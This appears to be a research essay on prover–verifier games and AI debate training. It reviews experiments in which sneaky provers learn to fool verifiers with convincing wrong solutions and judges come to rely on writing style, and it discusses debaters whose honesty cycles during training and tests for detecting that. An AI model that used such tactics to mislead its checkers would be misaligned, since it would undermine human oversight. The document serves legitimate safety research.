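The rules of the toy game make this possible because nobody can forge a "1". The prover can deceive only by staying silent, so it has no other trick to switch to, and the verifier has no earlier lesson to forget. In mathematics, by contrast, a false solution can resemble a true one in many ways. The proof for the toy game also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, that every message initially has some chance of being sent, and that a small adjustment to the loss keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain.

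Even here, the outcome depends on the order of play. If the prover's updates take the verifier's reply into account, the prover also learns to send blanks when the bit is 1, because honest proofs would make the verifier less likely to believe its blanks when the bit is 0.

The experimental result was consistent with the theorem. With 16 possible messages and five verifier updates for each prover update, the verifier learned the right rule after about 400 iterations. Anil and colleagues stopped training when the verifier passed its tests perfectly, so the run shows that training can reach the protocol, but only the theorem gives reason to think it would stay there.

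### Stress-testing a frozen verifier

A verifier can be accurate during training without checking the proofs. The prover's messages may contain some accidental feature that differs between true and false claims, and the verifier may learn to rely on that feature instead. Its accuracy would then last only until the prover's messages changed in that respect.

To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and tried to fool it in two ways. They kept training the prover, and they separately used a powerful optimiser to adjust each message directly to maximise the verifier's chance of accepting it. In the plus-sign game, the verifier still accepted every true claim. It accepted no false ones from the retrained prover and almost none of the optimised messages. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted everything, true or false.

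This is close to a direct measurement of exploitability, although an optimiser can miss a false message that would have worked. However, it covers only one checkpoint. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues say that the verifier's performance tended to fluctuate throughout training, so they reported the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four runs with different random seeds. The result shows that training can find a robust verifier, but not that the verifier at the end of the run would be robust. Without the training curve, we can't tell whether the fluctuation was noise or the start of a pursuit.

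### A fresh start in every round

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, scaled the idea up to language models in the GPT-4 family. They split their grade-school math problems in half so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same ones, and ran several rounds of the following steps.

1. Collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each.
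2. Reset the verifier to its original weights and train it to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. Reset the prover to its original weights and train it by reinforcement learning against the new, now frozen verifier. A prompt tells it at random to be helpful or sneaky.

The models carry nothing over between rounds, and only the verifier's mixture of examples changes. The verifier's training resembles fictitious play because the verifier responds to a record of all past provers, but each prover responds only to the latest verifier.

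Within a round, both versions of the prover became steadily more convincing, but accuracy rose and fell. The helpful prover mostly improved, then got worse towards the end of the round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the decline happened because the helpful and sneaky provers are one network with two prompts, so learning to be wrong in one role damages performance in the other.

Across rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps before it could write wrong solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. To check that the shared network wasn't the cause, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers only to be sneaky, and these also took longer against later verifiers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained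 vulnerable to some attacks until the last of the five rounds.

### When the verifier learns a style

This steady progress depended on the reward. The main reward puts convincingness first. It compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem, and any solution at or below that average receives −1, whether or not it is correct. A solution above the average receives the difference as a reward if its correctness fits the prover's role, and as a penalty if it doesn't.

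The alternative is a correctness-gated reward, which gives a fixed penalty to a helpful prover with a wrong answer or a sneaky prover with a right one. All other solutions earn the verifier's score. Under this reward, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5, so for a while retraining made the verifier easier to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles quickly settled into different writing styles. Since the helpful prover was mostly right and the sneaky one mostly wrong, the verifier could score well by recognising the style, and it learned little about mathematics. As evidence, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Under the gated reward, this model could tell the roles apart throughout training. Under the main reward, it could do so by the end of the first round but did little better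 than chance by the last.

A verifier that relies on style is open to the pursuit described above, since a sneaky prover can defeat it by changing its style. The dip in robustness could be a sign of this. It could also mean, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest, that they hadn't tuned the settings for this reward or that the verifier needed more rounds. One fall and one rise in robustness don't show a return to old strategies, which would require evidence that later sneaky provers reused the styles of earlier ones.

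The size of the verifier also mattered. The pattern was much the same when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but at a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. For example, one prover was asked for the age of a girl's father. The correct answer was 45, but the prover wrote a long preamble about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover never became more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

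### Why these curves do not show honesty oscillating

Across successive rounds, the helpful prover's accuracy rises, slips, and then drops to its starting level because the experimenters restore the original weights. This reset makes the plot look like a cycle, but in a real cycle, training on the reward would have to return the model to its earlier behavior.

The provers' assigned roles also rule out reading the changes in accuracy as cycling between honesty and deception. A sneaky prover's accuracy falls because its prompt asks for wrong answers and the trainers, who know the right ones, reward them. A helpful prover is rewarded for right answers. Neither prover learns for itself whether honesty or deception earns more reward, whereas a debater that had to learn this could become more or less honest over training. The slight drop at the end of a round can't come from the prover and verifier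 adapting to each other, because the verifier is frozen at that point.

In a less prominent experiment in the same study, the prover was assigned no role and its reward was simply the verifier's score. In each round, the prover's accuracy first improved, then collapsed as it found solutions that were wrong but convincing. Training stopped when accuracy fell below 20%, and the next verifier learned from solutions collected throughout the round. The collapse generally came later in later rounds, though less consistently with the verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute. With some of the larger verifiers, the prover eventually trained for all 8,000 steps without a collapse.

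If the same prover had continued into the next round, its accuracy would probably have recovered once the new verifier rejected its tricks, then collapsed again when it found others. The periods of high accuracy would have lengthened as the verifier improved. Because the prover is reset between rounds, no one can observe this cycle.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) also restart their models in each round, but they separate solving a problem from explaining it. They first train a solver only to get answers right, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it must argue for a wrong one. The faithful translator soon kept the solver's answer almost every time, and did so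 on 99.8% of new problems. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained with roughly the method of Kirchner and colleagues.

The stability is partly built in, because changing the answer always incurs a penalty, whatever the verifier does. Any back-and-forth adaptation would therefore have to occur in the arguments. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, but the published curves cover only those two rounds, too few to show an old strategy disappearing and returning. Faithfulness also differs from honesty, since a translator that is faithful to a wrong solution keeps the wrong answer. The reward accounts for this by penalising the translator for arguing convincingly in such cases.

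### What prover–estimator debate asks of training

In prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reverse the order of play, so Alice, the prover, leads and Bob, the estimator, follows. This is consistent with the finding that a prover who goes first reveals nothing, because the payoffs differ. Anil and colleagues' prover always has to argue for "yes", but Alice chooses which answer to defend. Under the theorem's conditions, an honest Alice earns a positive reward on average against any Bob, so she loses nothing by committing first.

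Their claim about training assumes a method that converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium. The July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in the main theorem, specifies how close to equilibrium training has to come. Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if neither player falls short of its best play by more than α, where

α < ε / ρ^(d+1).

Here *d* is the number of levels of subclaims, and ρ measures how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that a majority of published studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do, which makes ρ equal to 4. With three levels and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy only if α is below about 0.00004. An honest Alice can expect a reward of about 0.004 in this game, while up to 1 is at stake in the final round alone. A noisy reward curve could look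 flat while the players were still much further from equilibrium than the theorem requires.

The definition also requires Bob to have a nearly optimal response to every strategy that Alice could choose, including those she has abandoned. If Bob trains only against the current Alice, he may forget how to respond to some of her earlier strategies. The recommended extra updates give him time to relearn those responses before she changes again.

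### How fast each side should learn

In the two-chapter game, a checker that adapts quickly can keep the writer close to choosing each chapter half the time. The writer leads by hiding the error in chapter one with probability p, and the checker follows by finding its best response after each of the writer's updates. When p is above 1/2, the checker always reads chapter one, so the writer wins with probability 1 − p and gains by lowering p. When p is below 1/2, the writer gains by raising it. Starting from p = 0.8 with steps of 0.02, the writer reaches 0.5 in 15 updates and then stays within one step of it.

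The writer no longer cycles, but the checker now switches between always reading chapter one and always reading chapter two. A new writer could beat the checker's final version every time. A follower that learns quickly therefore stabilizes the leader but becomes unstable itself, so the leader's checkpoint is the one worth keeping. In prover–estimator debate, the leader is Alice, whose answers the trainers want. In a prover–verifier game where the verifier leads, the prover should be the fast learner for the same reason.

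Anil and colleagues' experience partly fits this. In the binary erasure channel game, they made the verifier learn faster, mainly so that it wouldn't learn to ignore the prover early on. In the plus-sign game, they began with equal updates and gave the prover more, up to 15 per step, whenever the verifier's accuracy had stayed above 75% for a while. They found that extra prover updates helped late in training, when the verifier was nearly robust. The best ratio of prover to verifier updates may therefore change during a run.

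A few extra updates don't give the verifier a full best response, though. In the inspection game, making the verifier learn four times as fast shortened the cycle but left the swings in honesty as wide as before.

### A test that failed to learn

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) implemented prover–estimator debate with small Llama models, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Much stronger models checked the last subclaim in each chain. The estimator trained after every iteration and the prover after every fifth, in line with the advice to update the follower more often.

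With one-billion-parameter models, the estimator's accuracy wavered around 0.6 and showed no clear trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. The prover's KL divergence, which measures how far its outputs have moved from the starting model's, stayed almost flat. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

Guan and Hou also ran debates with both models frozen, and the estimator's scores still fluctuated widely. Those fluctuations can only come from sampling different questions and debates, so the wavering curve in the training run doesn't by itself show a cycle. The prover hardly changed during training, so the estimator had little to adapt to. The run is an example of the failure to learn described in the first section.

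Guan and Hou conclude that the players converged to degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Their curves are evidence against this, because they show that the prover barely changed and so had not learned to exploit anything. Guan and Hou also see a structural conflict between the game's incentives and gradient training, which they think larger models wouldn't remove. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it. The main run's 100 iterations allowed only about 20 prover updates. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 0.5. The training also departs from the theory, because the estimator was trained on correct labels to be well calibrated rather than to minimize the prover's reward.

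### Newer runs that train both sides

Several recent methods train a language model together with a critic or judge, usually to improve the model's answers rather than to test its honesty. They differ mainly in how they keep the judge accurate as it learns.

In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a requirement that it expects an answer to violate, and an external validator checks whether the answer does. The critic cannot win with a false accusation, so the tactic that took over in the Qwen debates would not work here. A weaker cycle is still possible, in which the model neglects whichever requirements the critic has stopped naming. The critic cannot win against an answer that meets every requirement, so the cycle would end if the model became good enough to write such answers.

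*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) has no such validator. Its judge learns to tell reference answers from the model's own, and the model earns reward when the judge takes its answer for a reference. The reward comes from a slow-moving copy of the judge in training, which is meant to stop the judge from becoming too strong too quickly. Each update moves the copy's weights a fraction τ of the way towards the weights in training. With τ = 0.01, the copy needs 69 updates to cover half the distance to a new set of weights. On integer multiplication, the method matched training with a reward for verified answers. But each multiplication problem has only one right answer, which leaves little room for rival styles of answering.

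When one network both writes and verifies, its standards for verification can drift. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how an update to the shared weights can raise the reward just by making the verifier more permissive. No opponent gains from exposing the leniency, so nothing corrects it. The proposed remedies are to keep training the verifier on labelled examples and to penalise it for approving items that fail.

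The clearest published example of oscillation is in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), in which a critic learns to tell a model's answers from an expert's while the model learns to make its answers indistinguishable from the expert's. Training was stable on tasks with checkable answers, but when a seven-billion-parameter model learned to write poetry, the reward on held-out prompts oscillated around a rising trend. The researchers compare this to GAN training, where a strong discriminator can exploit temporary quirks of the generator and so keep changing the generator's target.

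This fits a pursuit better than anything in the prover–verifier experiments, and it appeared where theory suggests looking, on a task with many styles and no single right answer. It still doesn't prove cycling, because the model could have been returning to styles the critic had forgotten or moving among equally good styles, a possibility the researchers raise. If the reward came from a critic that was still changing, the score could also have moved without much change in the poems. A poem's style doesn't show whether its author is honest, so even a confirmed cycle here would be evidence only about this kind of training in general.

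## Telling a cycle from noise, and what one checkpoint shows

A score that rises and falls during training may reflect a cycle, sampling noise or aimless movement among equally good strategies. A flat score is just as ambiguous. In the invented game with three styles of argument, two copies of the same model each win exactly 50% of their debates against each other, even if both follow the loop described earlier and their share of honest arguments swings between 80% and 20%.

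Biologists call a related effect the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Simione and Nolfi (2019) encountered it when they evolved robot predators and prey in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. When neither side's score changes, both may have stopped improving or both may be improving equally fast, and when one side's score rises, that side may have improved or its opponent may have got worse. OpenAI reported the same ambiguity in 2019 for agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which the average reward matched its expected value even though the players were far from equilibrium and a skilled opponent could have exploited them.

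Simione and Nolfi distinguish local progress, against the current opponent, from global progress, against all possible opponents. Players in a cycle keep making local progress without global progress, so a test for cycling has to include opponents from other points in training.

### The cross-play matrix

To build a cross-play matrix, researchers save checkpoints of both players throughout training and later play every saved writer against every saved critic. In the invented tables below, each row is a critic's checkpoint, each column is a writer's, and each cell gives the writer's win rate in percent. The diagonal, where both checkpoints come from the same point in training, is 50% in all three tables, so the win rate recorded during training would be flat in each.

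With steady progress, each player beats all of its opponent's earlier versions and loses to all the later ones:

| | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Writer 4 | Writer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Critic 2 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Critic 3 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Critic 4 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Critic 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

At a standstill, it makes no difference which checkpoints meet, and only chance separates the cells:

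| | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Writer 4 | Writer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 50 | 49 | 52 | 50 | 51 |
| Critic 2 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| Critic 3 | 49 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Critic 4 | 50 | 48 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Critic 5 | 48 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 50 |

In a cycle, the advantage of a newer checkpoint disappears and then reverses as the gap grows:

| | Writer 1 | Writer 2 | Writer 3 | Writer 4 | Writer 5 |
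|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Critic 2 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Critic 3 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Critic 4 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Critic 5 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

Writer 4 beats critic 3 but loses to critic 1, which earlier writers had learned to beat. The last row repeats the first because critic 5 has returned to critic 1's strategy. The entries next to the diagonal look like steady progress, because each writer beats the critic just before it and loses to the one just after. The cycle is visible only in pairings further apart.

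In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in a real training run. Their agents played ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors per game and could remember the last three, and the researchers compared 100 checkpoints. When an agent trained only against its current self, each checkpoint beat the one before it but alternately won and lost against more distant ones. An agent that trained against its whole history produced results close to the first table. Each cell came from only 30 games, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points, but a pattern that runs across thousands of cells can still be visible.

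Flat win rates in the matrix don't prove that training has converged to honesty. The players may have learned nothing, or they may be drifting among strategies that win equally often but differ in how honest they are.

### What the debate matrix shows

Kenton and colleagues recognised that a stable win rate could hide two players changing together, so they made a partial matrix of win rates between checkpoints. Their game was a debate between a writer, Alice, and a critic, Bob, whose critiques were limited to 100 words. Each checkpoint played the opponent's checkpoints from the same point in training and from 5% of training earlier and later, so the matrix covers only a narrow band along the diagonal.

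Against a fixed Bob, newer versions of Alice win more often until about 40% of the way through training. The increase then becomes inconsistent, at about the same time as her accuracy levels off. Against a fixed Alice, newer versions of Bob do better for roughly the first 25% of training, and then that trend fades too. Kenton and colleagues suggest that each player may have stopped improving when its trend faded. They describe the later win rates as "somewhat stable" and see no clear cycling.

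The matrix provides evidence against some cycles. Players in a cycle keep adapting, so a newer writer should usually do better than a slightly older one against the same critic. This advantage did not continue past the 40% mark, as it should have if the run had contained wide swings that each lasted a fifth of training.

But slower or faster cycles could be missed. Suppose a newer checkpoint's advantage over an older one follows a sine wave as the gap between them grows, peaking at 10 percentage points. If one cycle takes 20% of training, checkpoints 5% of training apart show the full 10-point advantage. If a cycle takes the whole run, they show only 3 points, which could be mistaken for noise. If it takes 5%, they show no advantage, because the players are at the same stage of the cycle at every checkpoint.

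Twenty checkpoints allow 400 pairings, and a band this narrow covers only 58 of them. The missing pairings include the best tests for forgetting, such as whether the final Bob can still catch the errors Alice made early in training. Playing them would take more debates but no more training.

Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) had faced the same trade-off with GANs in *Skill Rating for Generative Models*. They played 20 checkpoints of a generator against 20 of its discriminator, then tried to save computation by omitting games between checkpoints far apart in training. A rating system like Elo could still track the generator's improvement, but they noted that the omitted games included some of the most informative ones, between early generators and late discriminators. Such a rating could not have revealed a cycle even with all the games included.

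### Measuring the cyclic part

With a full matrix, researchers can calculate how much of it is cyclic by splitting it into transitive and cyclic parts, as Balduzzi and colleagues did for self-play. The score for two moments of training is the margin after their checkpoints play each other in both roles. The cyclic part accounts for none of the squared margins in the first table and 93% in the third. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) uses the logarithm of the odds of winning instead of the margin, so that an Elo model fits a purely transitive game exactly.

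The cyclic percentage is misleading when checkpoints are equally strong. If the results of *n* such checkpoints differ only by chance, the transitive part accounts for an average of 2/*n* of the squared margins, and the cyclic part accounts for the rest. With 20 checkpoints, pure noise therefore looks 90% cyclic. Researchers should also compare the absolute size of the cyclic part with what chance would produce for the number of games played.

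Counting loops of three, as *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) does, has a similar weakness. When chance decides each pairing, about a quarter of all trios form a loop. The count also ignores how strong the loops are. *The Network HHD* (2020) illustrates this with two trios. In the first, A beats B and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 51% of the time. There is no loop, but the cyclic part is large because A should beat C almost every time. In the second, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 51% of the time. This forms a loop, but the cyclic part is tiny.

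Researchers can check for noise by randomly dividing the games into two halves and seeing whether the same loops appear in both. Even a real loop shows only that the strategies beat one another in a circle. To show that training is cycling, researchers also need evidence that later checkpoints return to earlier strategies, as critic 5 does in the table.

### Training a new opponent

A cross-play matrix includes only opponents that the run produced, whereas an exploitability test freezes one player and trains a new opponent to beat it. Calculating the true best response is impossible in large games, so *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) approximates it with search and reinforcement learning. The method learned to exploit even an AlphaZero agent.

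Because the frozen player no longer adapts, the new opponent faces an ordinary learning problem and may need only a small network. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied this test to Solly, an agent trained by self-play to play liar's poker. Against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, the new opponents earned an average reward of about 1.0 per round.

For an oversight game, researchers can train a new critic against a frozen writer, or a new prover against a frozen verifier, as Anil and colleagues did. Repeating the test throughout a run shows whether exploitability falls towards zero. In the invented debate game it never would, because a perfect exploiter would win between 52% and 59% of debates, depending on the point on the loop, compared with 50% at equilibrium. Telling 52% from 50% with confidence takes several thousand debates, so a smaller test could miss the cycle at points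 where the exploiter wins only 52%.

A trained exploiter also gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better exploiter might exist. Exploiter strength affected the conclusions of *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). When the exploiters had little data to learn from, agents from two of its training methods were harder to exploit than an agent trained by supervised learning. The comparison was less clear with the best exploiters found.

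High exploitability doesn't prove that training is cycling, since a player that never learned anything is exploitable too. An exploiter may also beat an honest player by fooling a gullible judge. Low exploitability at every checkpoint, measured with strong exploiters, would be good evidence against a wide cycle.

### Fixed questions, controls and repeated runs

All these tests measure who wins. To track honesty, researchers can give every checkpoint the same questions and record how often it argues for an answer it takes to be false, though they usually have to use a proxy such as accuracy. Recording which kinds of false argument appear also helps, because in a cycle the old kinds should return.

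A model's scores normally vary somewhat between checkpoints, even when it has no opponent. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation in ordinary language-model pretraining. Accuracy on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points in the last 30 checkpoints for models with a billion parameters. A two-point swing in a debate run may therefore have nothing to do with the game, but a fall from 95% to 42% would need another explanation.

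A comparison run with no learning, like Guan and Hou's, shows how much variation comes from sampling different questions and answers. A more specific control would freeze one player partway through and keep training the other. Ordinary training noise would continue, but swings that depend on both players adapting should stop.

Researchers can also repeat the whole run with different random seeds and look at each curve separately. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (Zou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports ten matched pairs of runs on a four-player card game. One run in each pair received an extra training signal based on how much each round changed the predicted chance of winning the match. When the researchers played the matched checkpoints against each other, the advantage repeatedly changed sides, and it peaked at different times in different pairs. They mention that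 self-play can cycle but don't claim that it did here. Without evidence that old strategies returned, irregular learning could explain the same curves.

### One checkpoint from a moving target

In the inspection game, a single checkpoint can reveal little about a run. The prover's honesty averages 75% over a full loop, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, but at any one checkpoint it could be anywhere from 42% to 95%.

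Suppose a tester picks one checkpoint at random and asks it *n* independent questions. If *p* is a checkpoint's true honesty rate, the variance of the measured score is

Var(*p*) + average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*.

The first term is the variation between checkpoints, and the second is the measurement error from asking a limited number of questions. Increasing *n* from 100 to 10,000 cuts the typical measurement error from about 4 points to 0.4. But the score's total standard deviation only falls from 19.2 points to 18.8, because asking more questions doesn't reduce the variation between checkpoints. Asking 100 questions of each of ten randomly chosen checkpoints estimates the run's average to within about 6 points, and uses a tenth as many questions as asking one checkpoint 10,000.

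Regularly spaced checkpoints can mislead. The prover's loop takes about 10.4 units of time. If the trainers save a checkpoint once per loop, honesty looks constant. If they save one every 10 units, each checkpoint records the prover slightly earlier in its loop than the last. Starting from the peak, ten such checkpoints would show honesty falling slowly from 95% to about half, which looks like one-way drift even though the prover would have completed more than eight full loops.

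Trainers who don't know how long a possible cycle lasts can save checkpoints at irregular intervals, with some groups close together. They also need a run long enough for the cycle to repeat several times, since random drift can easily produce a single fall and recovery.

### Does only the deployed checkpoint matter?

A developer could argue that cycling during training may not matter if the deployed weights are frozen and the model answers honestly on a large, representative test, because users never use the other checkpoints. This is reasonable for those weights and the kinds of question tested.

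But the result doesn't predict the effect of further training, which matters if debate training continues during deployment, as Buhl and colleagues propose. In the inspection game, testing the prover's honesty at its 95% peak would not show that honesty is about to fall. Testing both players might show this, because the verifier has already begun to check less often.

A good result can be accurate for one checkpoint and still not predict how a repeated run will turn out. Zou and colleagues selected a checkpoint from their first seed and tested it on held-out matches. It won 57.2% of 2,000 matches against its counterpart trained without the extra signal. They then trained five more pairs under a preregistered plan, and the extra signal helped in none of them. On average, it lowered the win rate against the models' common starting point by 2.8 percentage points.

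Heineman and colleagues found that, in the pretraining runs they studied, benchmarks whose scores varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between seeds, so they could use the variation within one run as a guide to the variation between runs. This shortcut may not work for a game that cycles, because several late checkpoints may all come from the same phase of the cycle.

A good test result also gives little information about how the model would do against opponents it no longer trains against. Writer 4 in the cycle table does well against recent critics but loses to critic 1. If a developer uses a debate-trained critic to monitor other models, those models might use a trick that the critic last saw early in training. The test would need to include such old tricks to reveal this weakness.

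### Choosing a good checkpoint

Choosing the best checkpoint is legitimate when the developer has trustworthy labels, makes claims only about the chosen weights and keeps those weights frozen. The final test has to use new questions. If 20 checkpoints all answer honestly 75% of the time and a tester asks each of them 100 questions, the highest score will average about 83% by luck alone.

Zou and colleagues guarded against this by using 40 pairs of matches to reject weak candidates, another 200 to choose among the rest, and a separate 1,000 for the final test. That procedure gives an unbiased estimate of the selected checkpoint's performance, but no evidence that training has converged, because even a run that cycles has a best checkpoint.

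Without labels, choosing a checkpoint by its training reward can mislead. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the checkpoint with the highest reward was worse than an earlier one. The win rate against the current opponent is no better a guide, for the reasons above. Beating a wide range of past and newly trained opponents is stronger evidence of skill at the game, but if the judge has a blind spot, the winner may just be the best at exploiting it.

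Experts could label a small sample instead. If they supply the correct answers to 100 questions, the trainers can reuse those answers for every checkpoint without further labelling. A sample of that size is enough to detect a swing in accuracy from 95% to 42%, but not a difference of two or three points. The trainers still wouldn't know how the model performs on other kinds of question. A model may be refuting old lies about mathematics while losing the ability to refute lies about contracts, so the best checkpoint for mathematics could be a poor choice for contracts.

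## Averaging and regularisation

If a run keeps circling, trainers can average over the run rather than use its final checkpoint, or they can change the learning rule so that the players spiral in towards the equilibrium. Averaging has the simpler theory, but its theorem applies to a mixture of all the strategies held during training, which developers don't usually deploy.

### Regret and the time average

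A player's regret is the total reward that the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight, minus what the player actually earned. A learning rule is no-regret if the player's average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose the writer and checker of the two-chapter game play 100 rounds. The writer hides the error in chapter one for 25 rounds, in chapter two for 50, then in chapter one again for 25. The checker reads chapter one for 50 rounds, then chapter two for 50. Each wins 50 rounds and would have won 50 by sticking to either chapter, so neither has any regret. Each has used both chapters equally often, which is the equilibrium mix, although every choice was predictable.

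In a zero-sum game this always happens. Let u(x, y) be the first player's reward, and let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies over T rounds. The players' regrets are

Regret₁ = max over x of Σ u(x, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

Regret₂ = Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min over y of Σ u(xₜ, y).

When we add them, the rewards actually earned cancel. Reward is linear in each player's probabilities, so the sum over past opponents equals T times the reward against the average opponent, and

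(Regret₁ + Regret₂) / T = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y).

The right-hand side is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities. If regret per round goes to zero, so does exploitability, a standard result that *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) states in this form. The proof doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the strategies in the last round.

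A learning rule's average strategy can therefore converge even if its current strategy never does. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that gradient descent with a fixed step has regret of at most order √T after T rounds in two-by-two games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium. The exploitability of the average strategy then falls like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* (2020) argues that only convergence of the last iterate describes how the system evolves.

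The cancellation needs a constant-sum game, which many prover–verifier games are not. In general, as *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (2020) notes, no-regret players approach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over *pairs* of strategies in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. A prover might be honest mainly in the periods when the verifier checks, and averaging each player's strategies separately would lose that connection.

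Low regret is also hard to achieve when the strategies are pieces of text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat debate as a repeated game with N possible statements, where N is 2ⁿ for statements of n bits. They assume that a debater can call on an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response to everything the opponent has said so far. Always playing that response is fictitious play, and no efficient algorithm that uses such an oracle can keep regret low in every game. Adding random noise to the total payoffs before the oracle picks a response keeps expected regret over T rounds to at most order √(T ln N). For statements of 1,000 bits, ignoring the constant factor, reducing regret to 0.05 per round takes about 280,000 rounds. The number would be infeasible if the bound grew with √N instead of √(ln N). In small debate experiments,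 adding noise improved the outcome in some settings.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) gives efficient algorithms for a more favourable case, in which a small, unknown set of strategies always yields higher rewards than the rest. Neither result shows that ordinary training of a language model has low regret.

### What gets averaged

The theorem covers *policy averaging*, in which trainers save the checkpoints and the deployed system picks one at random for each game. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, specify that the system must use the same checkpoint for the whole game. Drawing a new one for every move, or every sentence of a debate, would produce a different strategy to which the theorem doesn't apply. For a language model, policy averaging means storing many checkpoints and assigning each conversation to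 one of them.

*Weight averaging* takes the mean of the networks' weights and deploys one network. It takes little compute, but the resulting network may not behave like the average of the original networks. For example, if a model has a single weight, equal to its log-odds of being honest, and swings between 95% and 42% honesty, the average of the two rates is 68.5%, but the average weight gives 79%. In a large network, the two results could differ far more, in either direction.

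The bound on regret also relies on strategies being probabilities, which cannot grow without limit as weights can. In the xy game with simultaneous steps and η = 0.1, the average position after 100 steps is 0.26 from equilibrium, while the players' current position is 1.64 away. After 1,000 steps the players are 145 away, and their average is about 1.4 away, which is further than where they started.

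*Imitation* trains one new model to reproduce the behaviour of the whole set of checkpoints. Neural fictitious self-play (2016) does this with two networks, one that learns best responses and one that learns to copy the first network's past play. The theorem applies only as far as the copy is exact. If the copy's transcripts differ from the mixture's with probability at most δ against every opponent, its win rate is at most δ lower. But the copy learns from recorded games against past opponents, and a new kind of attack may lead to situations that those games don't cover.

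### An average debater still lies

Even perfect averaging only achieves the equilibrium's honesty rate. In the invented game with three styles of argument, averaging removes the swings between 20% and 80% honesty, but the resulting system still deceives in half its debates. In the inspection game, the averaged prover deceives a quarter of the time.

The method determines how deception is distributed across users. Under policy averaging, some users would get a checkpoint that is honest 95% of the time, and others would get one that is honest 42% of the time. A single model that imitated the mixture could be dishonest with anyone. A learning rule that made the last iterate converge would produce a model with the same overall rate of deception as the average.

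The model's rate of honesty would at least be stable, so unlike in a cycle, a test at the end of training would also be informative about its honesty after somewhat longer training. But the model would be fully honest only if honest argument beat every alternative. Honesty would then be a strict equilibrium, and the standard learning rules converge near such an equilibrium without averaging.

### Weight averaging in practice

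Weight averaging has no general guarantee for neural networks, but it works well in GANs. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, compared a plain average of the generator's weights with an exponential moving average, which is updated at every step by

average ← β × average + (1 − β) × current weights.

With β = 0.9999, the moving average reflects roughly the last 10,000 steps. Neither average feeds back into training, so averaging does not change the game between generator and discriminator.

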